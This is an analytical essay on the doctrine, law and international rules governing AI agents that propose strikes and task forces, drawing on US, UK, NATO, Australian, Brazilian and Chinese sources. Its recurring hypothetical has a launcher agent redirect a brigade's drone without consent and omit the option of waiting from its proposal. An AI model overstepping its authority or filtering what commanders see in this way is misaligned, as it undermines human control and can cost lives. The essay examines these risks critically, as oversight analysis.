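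JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Any document that AI helped to produce must be labelled as such, so a commander would know if AI helped to write a proposal. An expert "should" check the output when AI supports a risky decision. Staff "should" take care that the AI will work in its setting, which "may require" them to assess its effect on operational authorities and rules of engagement. The provisions closest to doctrine are therefore mostly recommendations, and no clause requires doctrine to exist before fielding. Teams can also tailor requirements that they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk.

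*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises the standard of "meaningful" control as vague because it has no measurable criteria when events move fast or when control is spread across several people and systems. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards now that a new government has strengthened its commitment to military AI. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether humans had been adequately involved in a series of strikes.

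Britain's Digital Targeting Web will soon be a large test of the rules. The government has pledged more than £1 billion for the system, which will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, and promised a minimal version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by RUSI, a London defence think tank, finds strong foundations but gaps in implementation, and recommends exercises at realistic scale. RUSI's earlier paper on the wider problem, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026), concludes that modern targeting needs changes in processes, culture and the delegation of authority as well as new technology. Delegation of authority is largely a matter of doctrine.

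### NATO's principles and allied doctrine

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024:

- **Lawfulness:** allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** they apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand and review how an application works.
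- **Reliability:** applications have defined uses, and allies test them for safety and security.
- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system.
- **Bias mitigation:** allies take steps to reduce unintended bias.

NATO's principles cover defence AI in general, so they apply to a tasking agent. They are political commitments rather than treaty law, and each ally has to turn them into its own rules. A NATO review board has been developing a certification standard that could make them more specific.

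No public allied doctrine on targeting or command appears to set rules for agents built on large language models, though restricted guidance may exist. The public edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, dates from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. NATO nonetheless bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025.

### The Australian debate

"The 90-Second War", a 2026 essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, argues that Western doctrine has not adapted to decision cycles shorter than 90 seconds. It contends that a human in the loop is a bottleneck at that speed, and that commanders can supervise but can no longer originate every decision.

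The evidence for the speed is weak. According to the essay's first endnote, neither the Pentagon nor US Central Command has publicly validated the 90-second figure, which comes from analysts' projections. The essay also estimates that people had under 48 seconds to review each target in the first 12 hours of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, based on about 900 strikes. That limit holds only if a single reviewer took every target in turn during those hours. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 40 minutes for each target, and staff could have reviewed planned targets days earlier.

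The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) covers all military AI, including support for tactical decisions. Its possible "control models" include human-on-the-loop supervision and even teaming between machines, so it does not assume that a person approves every action. An Accountable Officer must ensure that the control model is appropriate, but the policy gives that officer no guidance on how much time a person needs to exercise control, or on when events move too fast for a given control model.

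A sequel on The Cove says that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for a commander who approves a strike that AI has recommended. In its example, a model supplied by an allied country recommends a strike with a confidence score of 0.94, based on intelligence that allied analysts spent 16 hours building. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

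The March policy supports this second claim. It requires "informed judgement and care" and an identifiable official accountable for each outcome. But its examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who generally do not approve strikes. Commanders remain accountable for their own contribution, but the policy does not define an adequate check of a recommendation. According to the sequel, the two doctrine publications where such a standard would belong, on targeting and on the law of armed conflict, do not provide one, and work on the doctrine continues.

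The sequel accepts that the law still requires commanders to do what a reasonable commander would do to distinguish military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. But there is no agreed procedure for meeting that duty when the recommendation comes from a machine.

The sequel proposes a published matrix with a rule for every combination of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for the AI. Agreeing on all 45 rules could take a long time. The sequel also suggests procedures that a unit could try before its next exercise. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each. In another, the legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, which might well have exposed the weak identification at the sawmill. Starting with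 unit procedures seems sensible because they would give doctrine writers some experience to work from.

Australian officials have presented their approach as cautious. Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* describes a defence force moving towards decision aids that support human judgement and keep commanders accountable. If so, the missing standard matters more, because these are the systems for which commanders would need it.

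### A Brazilian design that leaves doctrine for later

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) sets out a careful design but leaves the question of doctrine for later. The September paper, from Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, describes a coordinating agent that splits a request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, each limited to certain tools and data. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems.

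The agents' freedom depends on the level of work. In administrative work, they may query non-sensitive data with considerable autonomy but may produce only reports and analyses. At the operational level, they may correlate information and propose courses of action, subject to the commander's approval. At the tactical level, they may issue only alerts and suggestions, and people directly control anything that affects a weapon.

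These limits are stricter than those in the launcher example, where the agent moved a drone without asking. Redirecting a drone would presumably count as affecting an operational system, so someone would have to approve it first. The approval step would not catch the agent's decision to search the sawmill and quarry but not the tunnel, or its failure to include the option to wait.

The proposal is conceptual, with no working prototype. Braga and colleagues plan to test one in a simulated joint exercise and measure how often people override the agents and how long approval takes. They describe the limits on force as consistent with Brazilian doctrine but leave checking compliance with it to future work. Their reference to the defence ministry's 2015 command-and-control doctrine still carries the note "verify current edition". A research paper can reasonably postpone this check, but a force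 about to field the system cannot, because doctrine could change which steps need approval and whose approval counts.

### What China has and has not made public

China's most specific official statement on the subject concerns weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it characterised by five features:

- enough force to kill
- no human intervention or control throughout the task
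- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effects
- an ability to learn and evolve beyond human expectations

If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would not cover one that can be switched off. An agent that proposes strikes would fall well outside the ban. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that statement does not cover the tasking of conventional forces either.

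Much less is public about AI in Chinese command posts. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" but did not explain how commanders would share decisions with machines. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued a trial outline for joint operations in 2020 but did not publish the text. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of Chinese-language journal articles, found that Chinese defence experts worried that military AI might not be trustworthy enough to use. These articles are discussions among specialists, not PLA rules.

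The PLA would probably keep important strike decisions with senior commanders, because the Communist Party insists on central control of the armed forces. The same preference could make AI attractive to headquarters as a way to direct units more closely. Both points are inferences from the PLA's political structure, and no published Chinese doctrine confirms them.

Chinese academic writing is more open about accountability, at least when the subject is the United States. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a commentary by Zhang Aoran, argues that "human-in-the-loop" can become a formality unless operators have enough information and time, a real veto and traceable records. It recommends recording the model version, the data sources, the outputs with their confidence levels, the human review and the commander's authorisation. These records would suit any tasking agent. The commentary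 describes risks shared by China and the United States but no PLA rule requiring such records.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiaries. A group of government experts has been working on elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block a text.

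The chair's 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over such weapons. The phrase looks like a compromise, since the United States has long preferred "judgment" while many other states want "control". As under the US directive, people could exercise some of that judgement beforehand, by limiting the types of target and the operation's area and duration. States would also have to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon.

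The draft does not reach decision-support systems. It would probably cover the launcher agent only if the rockets fired unless somebody stopped them.

Many states, but not all, support stronger rules. The Cove reports that 42 states, not including Australia, backed a September 2025 statement in favour of meaningful human control. Two months later, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, though General Assembly resolutions do not create binding law. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

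The expert group was due to report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Nothing the conference agreed could be binding before May 2027, because a new protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have consented to it. Meeting that date would require unusually quick consent. The protocol would then bind only the states that had consented.

### REAIM and the political declarations

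The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a wider scope than the Geneva talks. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. Both documents cover military AI in general, including its influence on human decisions. Under the blueprint, states should maintain appropriate human involvement, and responsibility stays with people. China supported the Call to Action but not the blueprint.

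At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not endorse it. The broadest international texts on tasking agents therefore do little to constrain the two countries with the most advanced military AI programmes.

A separate US-led Political Declaration from 2023 also covers decision-support systems and calls for testing, oversight and accountability. Australia's March policy states that it implements the declaration and the first two REAIM texts. Non-binding commitments can therefore still have an effect when a government writes them into rules its staff must follow.

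| International text | Does it reach decision-support systems? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | No, unless they form part of a system that engages targets by itself | No |
| REAIM texts | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration | Yes | No |
| NATO principles | Yes | Politically, not legally |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | Disputed | Yes, the states that are party to it |

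Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Britain, Australia, Brazil and China are parties to the protocol, and the United States is not. An agent that only drafts proposals is hard to call a weapon, but one that changes how a force finds and chooses its targets might count as a method of warfare. The Australian sequel recommends a fresh review of a decision-support system whenever its underlying model changes. An agent built on a commercial model could need frequent reviews under this rule, but a review of an older model would be poor evidence of how the new one will choose between sites.

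## How missing doctrine can hold back a system that works

None of the rules described so far clearly stops a force from giving its units a planning agent before anyone has written doctrine for it, but the units may get little use from it. Missing doctrine can hold back a system through a formal or a practical gate. A formal gate is a rule that forbids fielding, as the US directive does for some autonomous weapons until officials have verified the doctrine. At a practical gate, units have the system and no rule forbids it, but they cannot use it as intended.

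A practical gate is harder to see than a formal one because nobody signs a refusal. It is also harder to remove. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the staff would still need training.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change". It would probably bring the launcher agent under the directive, but the revised text would determine whether anyone had to check the agent's doctrine before fielding.

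### Why units may not use what they have

A unit may have nobody with the authority to act on the agent's output. At 02:55 the launcher agent reports a vehicle to the commander, which it has identified with 75 per cent confidence. Existing doctrine lets the commander validate the target, but assumes that analysts identified it and certified specialists estimated the damage. If nobody has decided whether the agent's work can replace theirs, a careful operations officer will have the staff repeat the identification and the damage estimate. The agent then saves no time, even though it worked perfectly, and the launcher leaves at 03:10.

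The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used AI to do its targeting with far fewer people, had a milder version of this problem. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that these staff savings had not yet changed doctrine or the corps-level fire support staffs across the Army. The corps went ahead without new doctrine, but the lack of it seems to have slowed the spread of its methods to the rest of the Army.

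Testers also cannot pass or fail an agent until the force agrees how it will be used. An agent that identifies three vehicles in four correctly may be acceptable for choosing where a drone should look next, even though its errors waste one flight in four. If the force uses the same agent to choose rocket targets, one strike in four hits the wrong vehicle.

In May 2025, US Army War College staff used Donovan, Scale AI's planning system, in a week-long classified war game and saw how much the intended use matters. Planners need movement times, and Donovan guessed at them from its data instead of calculating them. It was also weak at reasoning about geography and retained little from earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. Wilcox and Pfaff conclude that buyers have to know what they want the software to do, so that if they want movement tables, they choose software that can calculate.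 Models have improved a great deal since, so the game is poor evidence about today's agents, but the point about buyers still holds.

Training also depends on doctrine, because instructors need agreed material to teach. Nichols reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, reached 1.5 million users in six months. But using a chatbot to edit a briefing does little to prepare someone to supervise an agent that moves drones. Wilcox and Pfaff argue that a staff cannot go from many people to a few without changing how those people think and how the force organises them. Fletcher reports in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) that the Army is creating robotics technicians to advise commanders on autonomous systems. These technicians should help with drones, but it is less clear that they will know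 when to doubt a planning agent.

Training only some sections can make matters worse. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) warns that a staff loses synchronisation when teams that depend on each other work at very different speeds. Canter writes about Pentagon paperwork, where software to automate staff work already exists but "the concepts and guidance needed to effectively scale do not". A targeting cell could lose synchronisation in the same way. An intelligence section with an agent might produce a proposal in 15 minutes and then wait an hour for a legal adviser who still works from a folder.

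Working with allies adds another set of procedures. If the brigade at the bridge belonged to an ally, its rules might require its commander's consent before anyone took the drone, while the agent would be following American guidance. There is little direct evidence of such clashes between allies. The closest evidence is about friction within a single force. *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) describes friction among services and headquarters from old platforms, classification barriers and competing standards.

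Its author, John Herrman, a retired US Army colonel, gives an example from the 2017 campaign against Islamic State. The Army's fire-control software and its rocket launchers measured a target's elevation from different baselines, so rockets fired from one area landed five to ten metres off, which could be catastrophic in a city. This mismatch lasted for weeks within a single army, and similar ones could certainly arise between two armies' AI agents.

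Commanders may also fear blame. Herrman considers persuading leaders to act on an agent's output harder than building the system and attributes this to trust, but fear of blame probably contributes. A commander who follows doctrine and hits the wrong vehicle can at least show that they followed procedure. Without doctrine on agents, a commander looks reckless for trusting the agent if the vehicle was a timber lorry, and negligent for ignoring it if the launcher fires again. Asking for more checks is safer for the commander's career, even when it lets the launcher escape.

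Slow adoption may have causes other than missing doctrine. In DefenseScoop's *Army Futures Command's Gen. Rainey reflects on AI's potential in modern warfare*, an older account of a Scale AI event, General James Rainey agreed that the military had "a tech adoption problem" rather than a technology problem. But he put much of the blame on data, saying the Army could not have used a model that could find every Russian tank in an area because its data were such a mess. A lack of money can also hold a system back. The programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay to fix the faults found in the war game, so Donovan did not improve. New doctrine alone will not help much where data are poor or nobody can fund repairs.

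### When technology and doctrine are out of step

In the table below, the technology is ready if the agent does its job reliably enough in realistic conditions. Doctrine is ready if the force has published and taught rules on who may act on the agent's output and after which checks.

| | Doctrine ready | Doctrine not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology ready** | The agent consults the brigade before taking its drone. The commander sees the assumption about lorries and knows which checks staff have made. The force can field the agent. | The proposal is sound, but staff repeat the work by hand and the launcher escapes. Or staff act on it under rules they make up that night, and the brigade loses its drone during the crossing. |
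| **Technology not ready** | The agent mistakes a timber lorry for the launcher. The rules require a second source before a strike, and an analyst catches the error. The agent has cost time and gained nothing. | The agent makes the same mistake and nobody has the job of looking for it. The rockets may hit the lorry. |

Without doctrine, staff may neglect a working agent or improvise how they use it. Neglect wastes money and perhaps an opportunity. Improvisation is more worrying because it can look like success for a long time. A watch officer who lets the agent move drones without asking will seem efficient until a brigade needs a drone that the agent has sent elsewhere.

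Writing doctrine for an agent that does not yet work has some value because it gives testers an intended use to test against and limits the harm if the military fields the agent early because of a war. But the writers may guess wrong about what the software will be good at. An immature agent with no doctrine belongs in exercises, where a mistaken strike does no harm.

An agent can also move from one row of the table to the other without any action by the unit, if the supplier replaces the underlying model with one that is better at reading infrared images but worse at detecting outdated maps.

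### The case for doctrine first

Herrman's main example is the fall of France in 1940. France had a strong army but kept to static defences and slow couriers, while Germany had rewritten its doctrine to exploit radio. Herrman wants doctrine to treat an agent as an accountable member of the staff, but "accountable" is an odd word for software, since nobody can discipline it. The practical suggestion behind this, that commanders should train with agents and try them in war games before depending on them, is better.

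Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* warns against layering new tools onto an outdated way of fighting and calls for an authoritative joint concept for war with AI. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would sponsor the concept, and the J-7, the Joint Staff directorate responsible for joint doctrine, would lead the writing. The services would then turn the concept into training and force design.

Both authors have a commercial interest in the doctrine they propose. Scale AI makes Donovan, and Herrman co-founded Exia Labs, whose planning products appear in the article. Doctrine that gave agents a permanent place on every staff would benefit both companies, and neither author asks the Pentagon to stop buying agents until the doctrine is ready. This is a reason to look closely at which limits they propose, though it does not make them wrong.

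Scale AI's most useful proposal is to grade a machine's authority instead of relying on phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". It names three levels of authority: advise, recommend and orchestrate. Doctrine would set the level according to three things:

- the function, such as logistics or the use of lethal force
- the echelon, meaning the level of headquarters
- the consequence of a mistake

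Machines could support planning, logistics, battle management and the combining of intelligence more fully and sooner than other functions. Lethal, politically sensitive or escalatory functions would need more human judgement and legal assurance. Scale AI would also treat well-connected headquarters differently from units under jamming. Elaborate agents are realistic now at those headquarters, while jammed units need simpler tools and a clear way to continue without them.

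The company does not define the three levels precisely, but they could apply to the launcher agent roughly as follows. The agent might orchestrate its own search of reports and maps, because a wasted search does little harm. It might only recommend an identification, with the 20 per cent assumption shown on the screen. It might only advise on the strike, leaving targeting staff to draw up the options, including waiting.

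The drone is the hard case because moving a sensor sounds like routine battle management, but taking this one from the bridge could lead to deaths in the brigade. A scheme based mainly on function would probably let the agent move it alone. Grading by consequence should catch this, but neither the agent nor the watch officer knew about the crossing. Doctrine would need a rule that works without that knowledge. One possibility is that no agent may take a sensor from a unit without that unit's agreement, unless the joint force commander has approved the exception in advance. The rule would add a delay of a few minutes, and the force would sometimes lose a launcher as a result.

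### The case for learning from use

Nichols proposes that the Pentagon organise agents under human commanders, qualify those agents on real missions and run them on models that units control. Since software cannot be held accountable, the commander would hold all authority and be responsible for every risk. The approach borrows from mission command. A commander would learn what the agents can do, tell them the intent and build trust by watching how they perform when out of contact.

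Nichols bases this on an unusual hobby, running dozens of agents on computers in a Maryland basement to find underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. That is real practice in giving agents intent, but a bad purchase is a much smaller mistake than a strike on the wrong lorry.

Test results that Nichols cites from Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that measures AI systems, are a better argument for learning from use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours. But it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Because its abilities are this uneven, a general rule for "agents" will be too strict for some jobs and too loose for others. Nichols suggests judging agents task by task, much as forces certify people and units.

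Wilcox and Pfaff also want experience to come early, but from war games at military colleges. Even Scale AI expects the experience of lower-level units to provide the main lessons for doctrine. It proposes a fixed process for turning lessons from exercises into short doctrinal notes, tables of authority and updated TTPs, and wants the exercises to include jamming, false data and deception. The two camps largely agree that forces learn by using the systems. They disagree over whether forces should learn in exercises or on real missions, where other people suffer the consequences of mistakes.

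Herrman's account of the misdirected rockets is evidence against relying on real missions alone to find faults. The battalion had been firing for weeks, the strikes seemed successful, and nobody had complained. It found the error only after a commander questioned the results and the unit began assessing every strike.

### What happened with tanks and aircraft

The history of the tank offers some support to both sides. Wilcox and Pfaff recount that armies first gave tanks to the infantry, so the tanks advanced no faster than soldiers could walk. This limited the tank in practice, but the armies did have doctrine, because they fitted the tank into their existing doctrine for infantry. Something similar could easily happen with agents. Wilcox and Pfaff expect generative AI to remain underused if staffs only use it to speed up their old processes.

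The German case partly supports putting doctrine first. The army issued *Truppenführung*, the command manual that Herrman credits, in 1933 and formed its first armoured divisions in 1935. But the manual drew on experience from the First World War and years of exercises. Germany's success in the 1940 campaign also had other causes, including the decision to send the main armoured thrust through the Ardennes.

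Aviation better shows the need to learn from use. At first, sceptical commanders used aircraft only for reconnaissance, and even Billy Mitchell, later a champion of air power, thought aviation should come under the Signal Corps. Enthusiasts then made the opposite mistake and overestimated air power. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet argued that bombers could force an enemy to surrender without costly ground battles. American airmen entered the Second World War with a doctrine that bombers could fight their way to German targets by day without escorts. Heavy losses in 1943 showed that this was wrong, and they changed the doctrine.

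In both cases good doctrine followed experience, but much of the useful experience came from exercises and earlier wars, and somebody had to write it down and teach it. Writers who know how these cases turned out can also find a precedent for almost any advice. The comparison with agents is weakest on time, because armies had about two decades between the world wars to work out what tanks were for, while a commercial model may be out of date within months.

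### How the 2026 US strategy treats barriers

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, orders an "AI-first" force and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the strategy's seven leading projects is Agent Network, which covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project had six months to give its first demonstration with users.

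The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says such barriers now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

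Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive the directive's check on doctrine. But the directive reserves that power for the deputy secretary, and it is unclear which text would prevail. This uncertainty makes the Senate committee's proposal to put the review into law more important, because the board could not waive a statute.

The strategy's public text never uses the word "doctrine", but it covers some of the same subjects. Each service chief and combatant commander must name an AI Integration Lead, who is responsible for developing AI alongside ways of fighting. The Joint Staff must report progress every quarter, and exercises without meaningful use of AI face a funding review. These measures should produce a lot of experience, but the strategy does not say who must turn that experience into agreed rules on authority.

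Two parts of the strategy could make doctrine harder to write. The Pentagon wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release, but joint targeting doctrine has taken five years or more to revise. Doctrine will therefore have to describe functions and authority in general terms and leave the behavior of particular models to tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). The strategy also bases funding mainly on measures of use and mission impact. Measuring use rewards a unit for running an agent even if nobody has decided who may act on the agent's proposals.

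A board that removes barriers can waive formal requirements quickly, but it has less power over practical obstacles. It cannot waive a commander's fear of blame or an ally's procedures. A monthly meeting on waivers also does little about the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to training and doctrine, which the Senate Appropriations Committee criticizes in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

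### Anthropic and the supplier's gate

A company can also restrict how its model is used through its supply terms. The January strategy calls for models free of usage limits that "may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. In February and March, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association describes as unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

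Doctrine would normally set out who may use a system, for what and after which checks. Anthropic's terms only barred customers from certain uses of its models. They would probably have allowed the launcher agent as described, because a commander approves each strike, but they might well have ruled out the version in which the rockets fire unless somebody stops them. The US directive would already require senior officials to review that version. In this example, the terms and the directive therefore constrain nearly the same uses, and neither prevents the agent from moving the brigade's drone.

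Each side has a reasonable case. A supplier may know better than its customers where a model fails, and its terms can stay in place when a government loosens its own rules. But voters cannot remove a company's managers, and a force that uses several suppliers could end up with several sets of limits. A commander would not want to discover one of those limits during an operation. A supplier's terms also bind only its own customers, so the Pentagon can turn to a company that sets fewer limits.

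"Any lawful use" removes the supplier's limits and leaves only those set by law, policy and doctrine. The directive still covers autonomous weapons, but it does not apply to agents that propose tasks. Doctrine on agents is also mostly missing, so the law of war and targeting procedures written for human staffs provide nearly all the limits on these agents.

### Who would write the doctrine

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, saying that autonomy and robotics had "enormous implications" for doctrine as well as equipment and organisation. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of autonomous systems across the force. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. A team called Project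 Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

The Senate committee's June draft would make a similar command responsible for "doctrine development", joint training and interoperability, which would address several of the practical barriers at once. The Arms Control Association says the draft requires the command, while the Senate Armed Services Committee says it permits one. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) adds that the command would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment. Combining these jobs should allow manuals to be corrected sooner after a failed test. But it would also let one organisation buy a system, judge whether it works and write the rules for using it, which is a good reason to keep an independent tester.

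The Pentagon describes the mandate more narrowly. In a memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent, Project Agincourt's leaders said that the command's mission now had official approval and that the command would integrate the joint force and industry to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Their description does not mention doctrine. It is also about drones and robots more than headquarters software, so an agent that reads reports and ranks targets has no obvious place in it.

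As of early December the command existed mainly as a plan. The memo set these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

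A new combatant command of this kind needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, but this would presumably produce a weaker organisation. The start-up funds are also uncertain because they are due to come from a budget reconciliation bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

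Each service will set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Army is also establishing a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under a memo of 1 October (Scanlon, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, 2026). Each service could write its own procedures for agents, which would recreate within one country the problem that allies already have.

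The J-7 seems the more natural choice to write doctrine for agents that task forces. It already handles joint doctrine, and these agents work across every service's sensors and weapons. The new command could contribute what it learns about drones. Even if the command opens by its deadline, that will be almost 21 months after the January strategy ordered work on Agent Network, so staffs will have had plenty of time to form their own habits with agents.

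## Whether a commander can still judge and be held responsible

The rules described so far depend on a person who exercises judgement before a strike and answers for it afterwards. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that agents built on language models leave that person too little to judge in some parts of the kill chain. A separate legal difficulty is that war crimes depend mostly on what people intended, and nobody may have intended an agent's mistake.

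### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents that do intelligence analysis, battle management and data fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. The argument has five steps:

1. Language-model agents do these jobs better than older software because they take initiative, interpret what they receive, pursue goals and have a dynamic memory.
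2. Each of those features moves decisions about what to believe or what to do from people to the agent.
3. These decisions largely settle which target a force strikes and why.
4. Human judgement over a strike has to be part of the explanation and justification of what happened. It is not enough that the strike needed a person's signature.
5. A person who approves such an agent's output therefore does not exercise the judgement that the UN and REAIM texts call for. If that judgement is necessary, a force cannot justify using these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

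| Feature | Example of what the agent can do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor, or accept lower confidence because tree shade once changed a vehicle's colour | When the evidence is good enough and when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | Reconcile a video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" | Which source to believe |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Break an order to keep control of the air into smaller goals, and reorder them when a new radar track appears | What the commander's intent means in practice |
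| Dynamic memory | Recall that a similar radar pattern came before an ambush, and raise the threat level | Which past events matter to the present one |

Unlike a fixed-rule alert, an agent can take a new instruction halfway through an operation, such as to find which of several trucks holds a hostage. It might notice that three cameras show a little blue matching the hostage's clothes. Nobody told the agent to look for blue cloth, so nobody has judged whether blue cloth is good evidence.

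Written rules only partly solve this. If a force tells an agent to consult a person whenever an identification is uncertain, the agent still has to decide whether 75 per cent confidence counts as uncertain.

Davidovic accepts that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents, and finds no public evidence that Anduril's battle-management platform, Lattice, is built around one. She relies instead on stated plans, including a $100 million Pentagon prize for software that directs autonomous vehicles from plain-language orders. The paper was published in April 2026, and the launch of Agent Network two months later makes this part of the argument harder to dispute.

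### Testing, monitoring and the final decision

One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide every step, but argues that when an agent sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans from memory, people are too far removed from the outcome for either the developer's intent or the commander's to explain it. This seems too sweeping. The launcher agent took the brigade's drone because people had given it a tool for moving drones and guidance that ranked launchers above bridges, and any investigator would list both among the main causes.

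Monitoring the agent as it works might also count as human judgement. Davidovic considers this a serious objection, because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who want people in the kill chain. But no person could follow all of an agent's processing in real time, so the monitor would have to be another AI tool that does its own interpreting. The people supervising that tool would then judge whether the agents were working properly, not whether a vehicle was a launcher.

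The most intuitive objection is that a commander still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was in the area and that the suspect has the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, so the prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. Anyone explaining the mistake would point to what the officer left out, not to the prosecutor's decision to charge. The commander in the launcher example, who never saw the option of waiting, is in much the same position.

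### A ban or other safeguards

Davidovic weighs two policy responses, one of which is to ban language-model agents from data fusion and battle management. Davidovic rejects a ban as unrealistic because companies are already building and selling such agents, but leaves open whether it would be right in an ideal world.

The other response is to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot work. Davidovic would put more effort into new tests, including tests of people and agents together, and into technical controls that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. Governments would also limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome, based on whether they want that judgement for safety, responsibility, human dignity or stable institutions.

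The technical controls are the most concrete of these ideas. Ordinary code could block any order that takes a drone from a unit without the unit's consent, and the agent could not reason its way around the rule. It is less clear how the reforms fit the main conclusion. If human judgement is necessary and these agents make it impossible, better testing makes them safer but still does not justify using them. Davidovic seems to accept this for the sake of being practical.

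### Human staffs also filter

Human collection managers, analysts and targeting staff also decide what a commander sees, making the same choices that the launcher agent took over. If commanders can't exercise real judgement when they reason from selected evidence, then they have rarely exercised real judgement. Davidovic's analogy is open to this objection because the police officer who leaves out the alibi is human.

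The argument still holds against the objection in a narrower form. It shows little about the commander alone and more about the staff as a whole. The international texts call for human judgement, but not all of it has to be the commander's. The commander may never hear of an informant's report that an analyst dismisses, but a trained person has weighed it and can explain the decision later, which is not true when the agent dismisses it.

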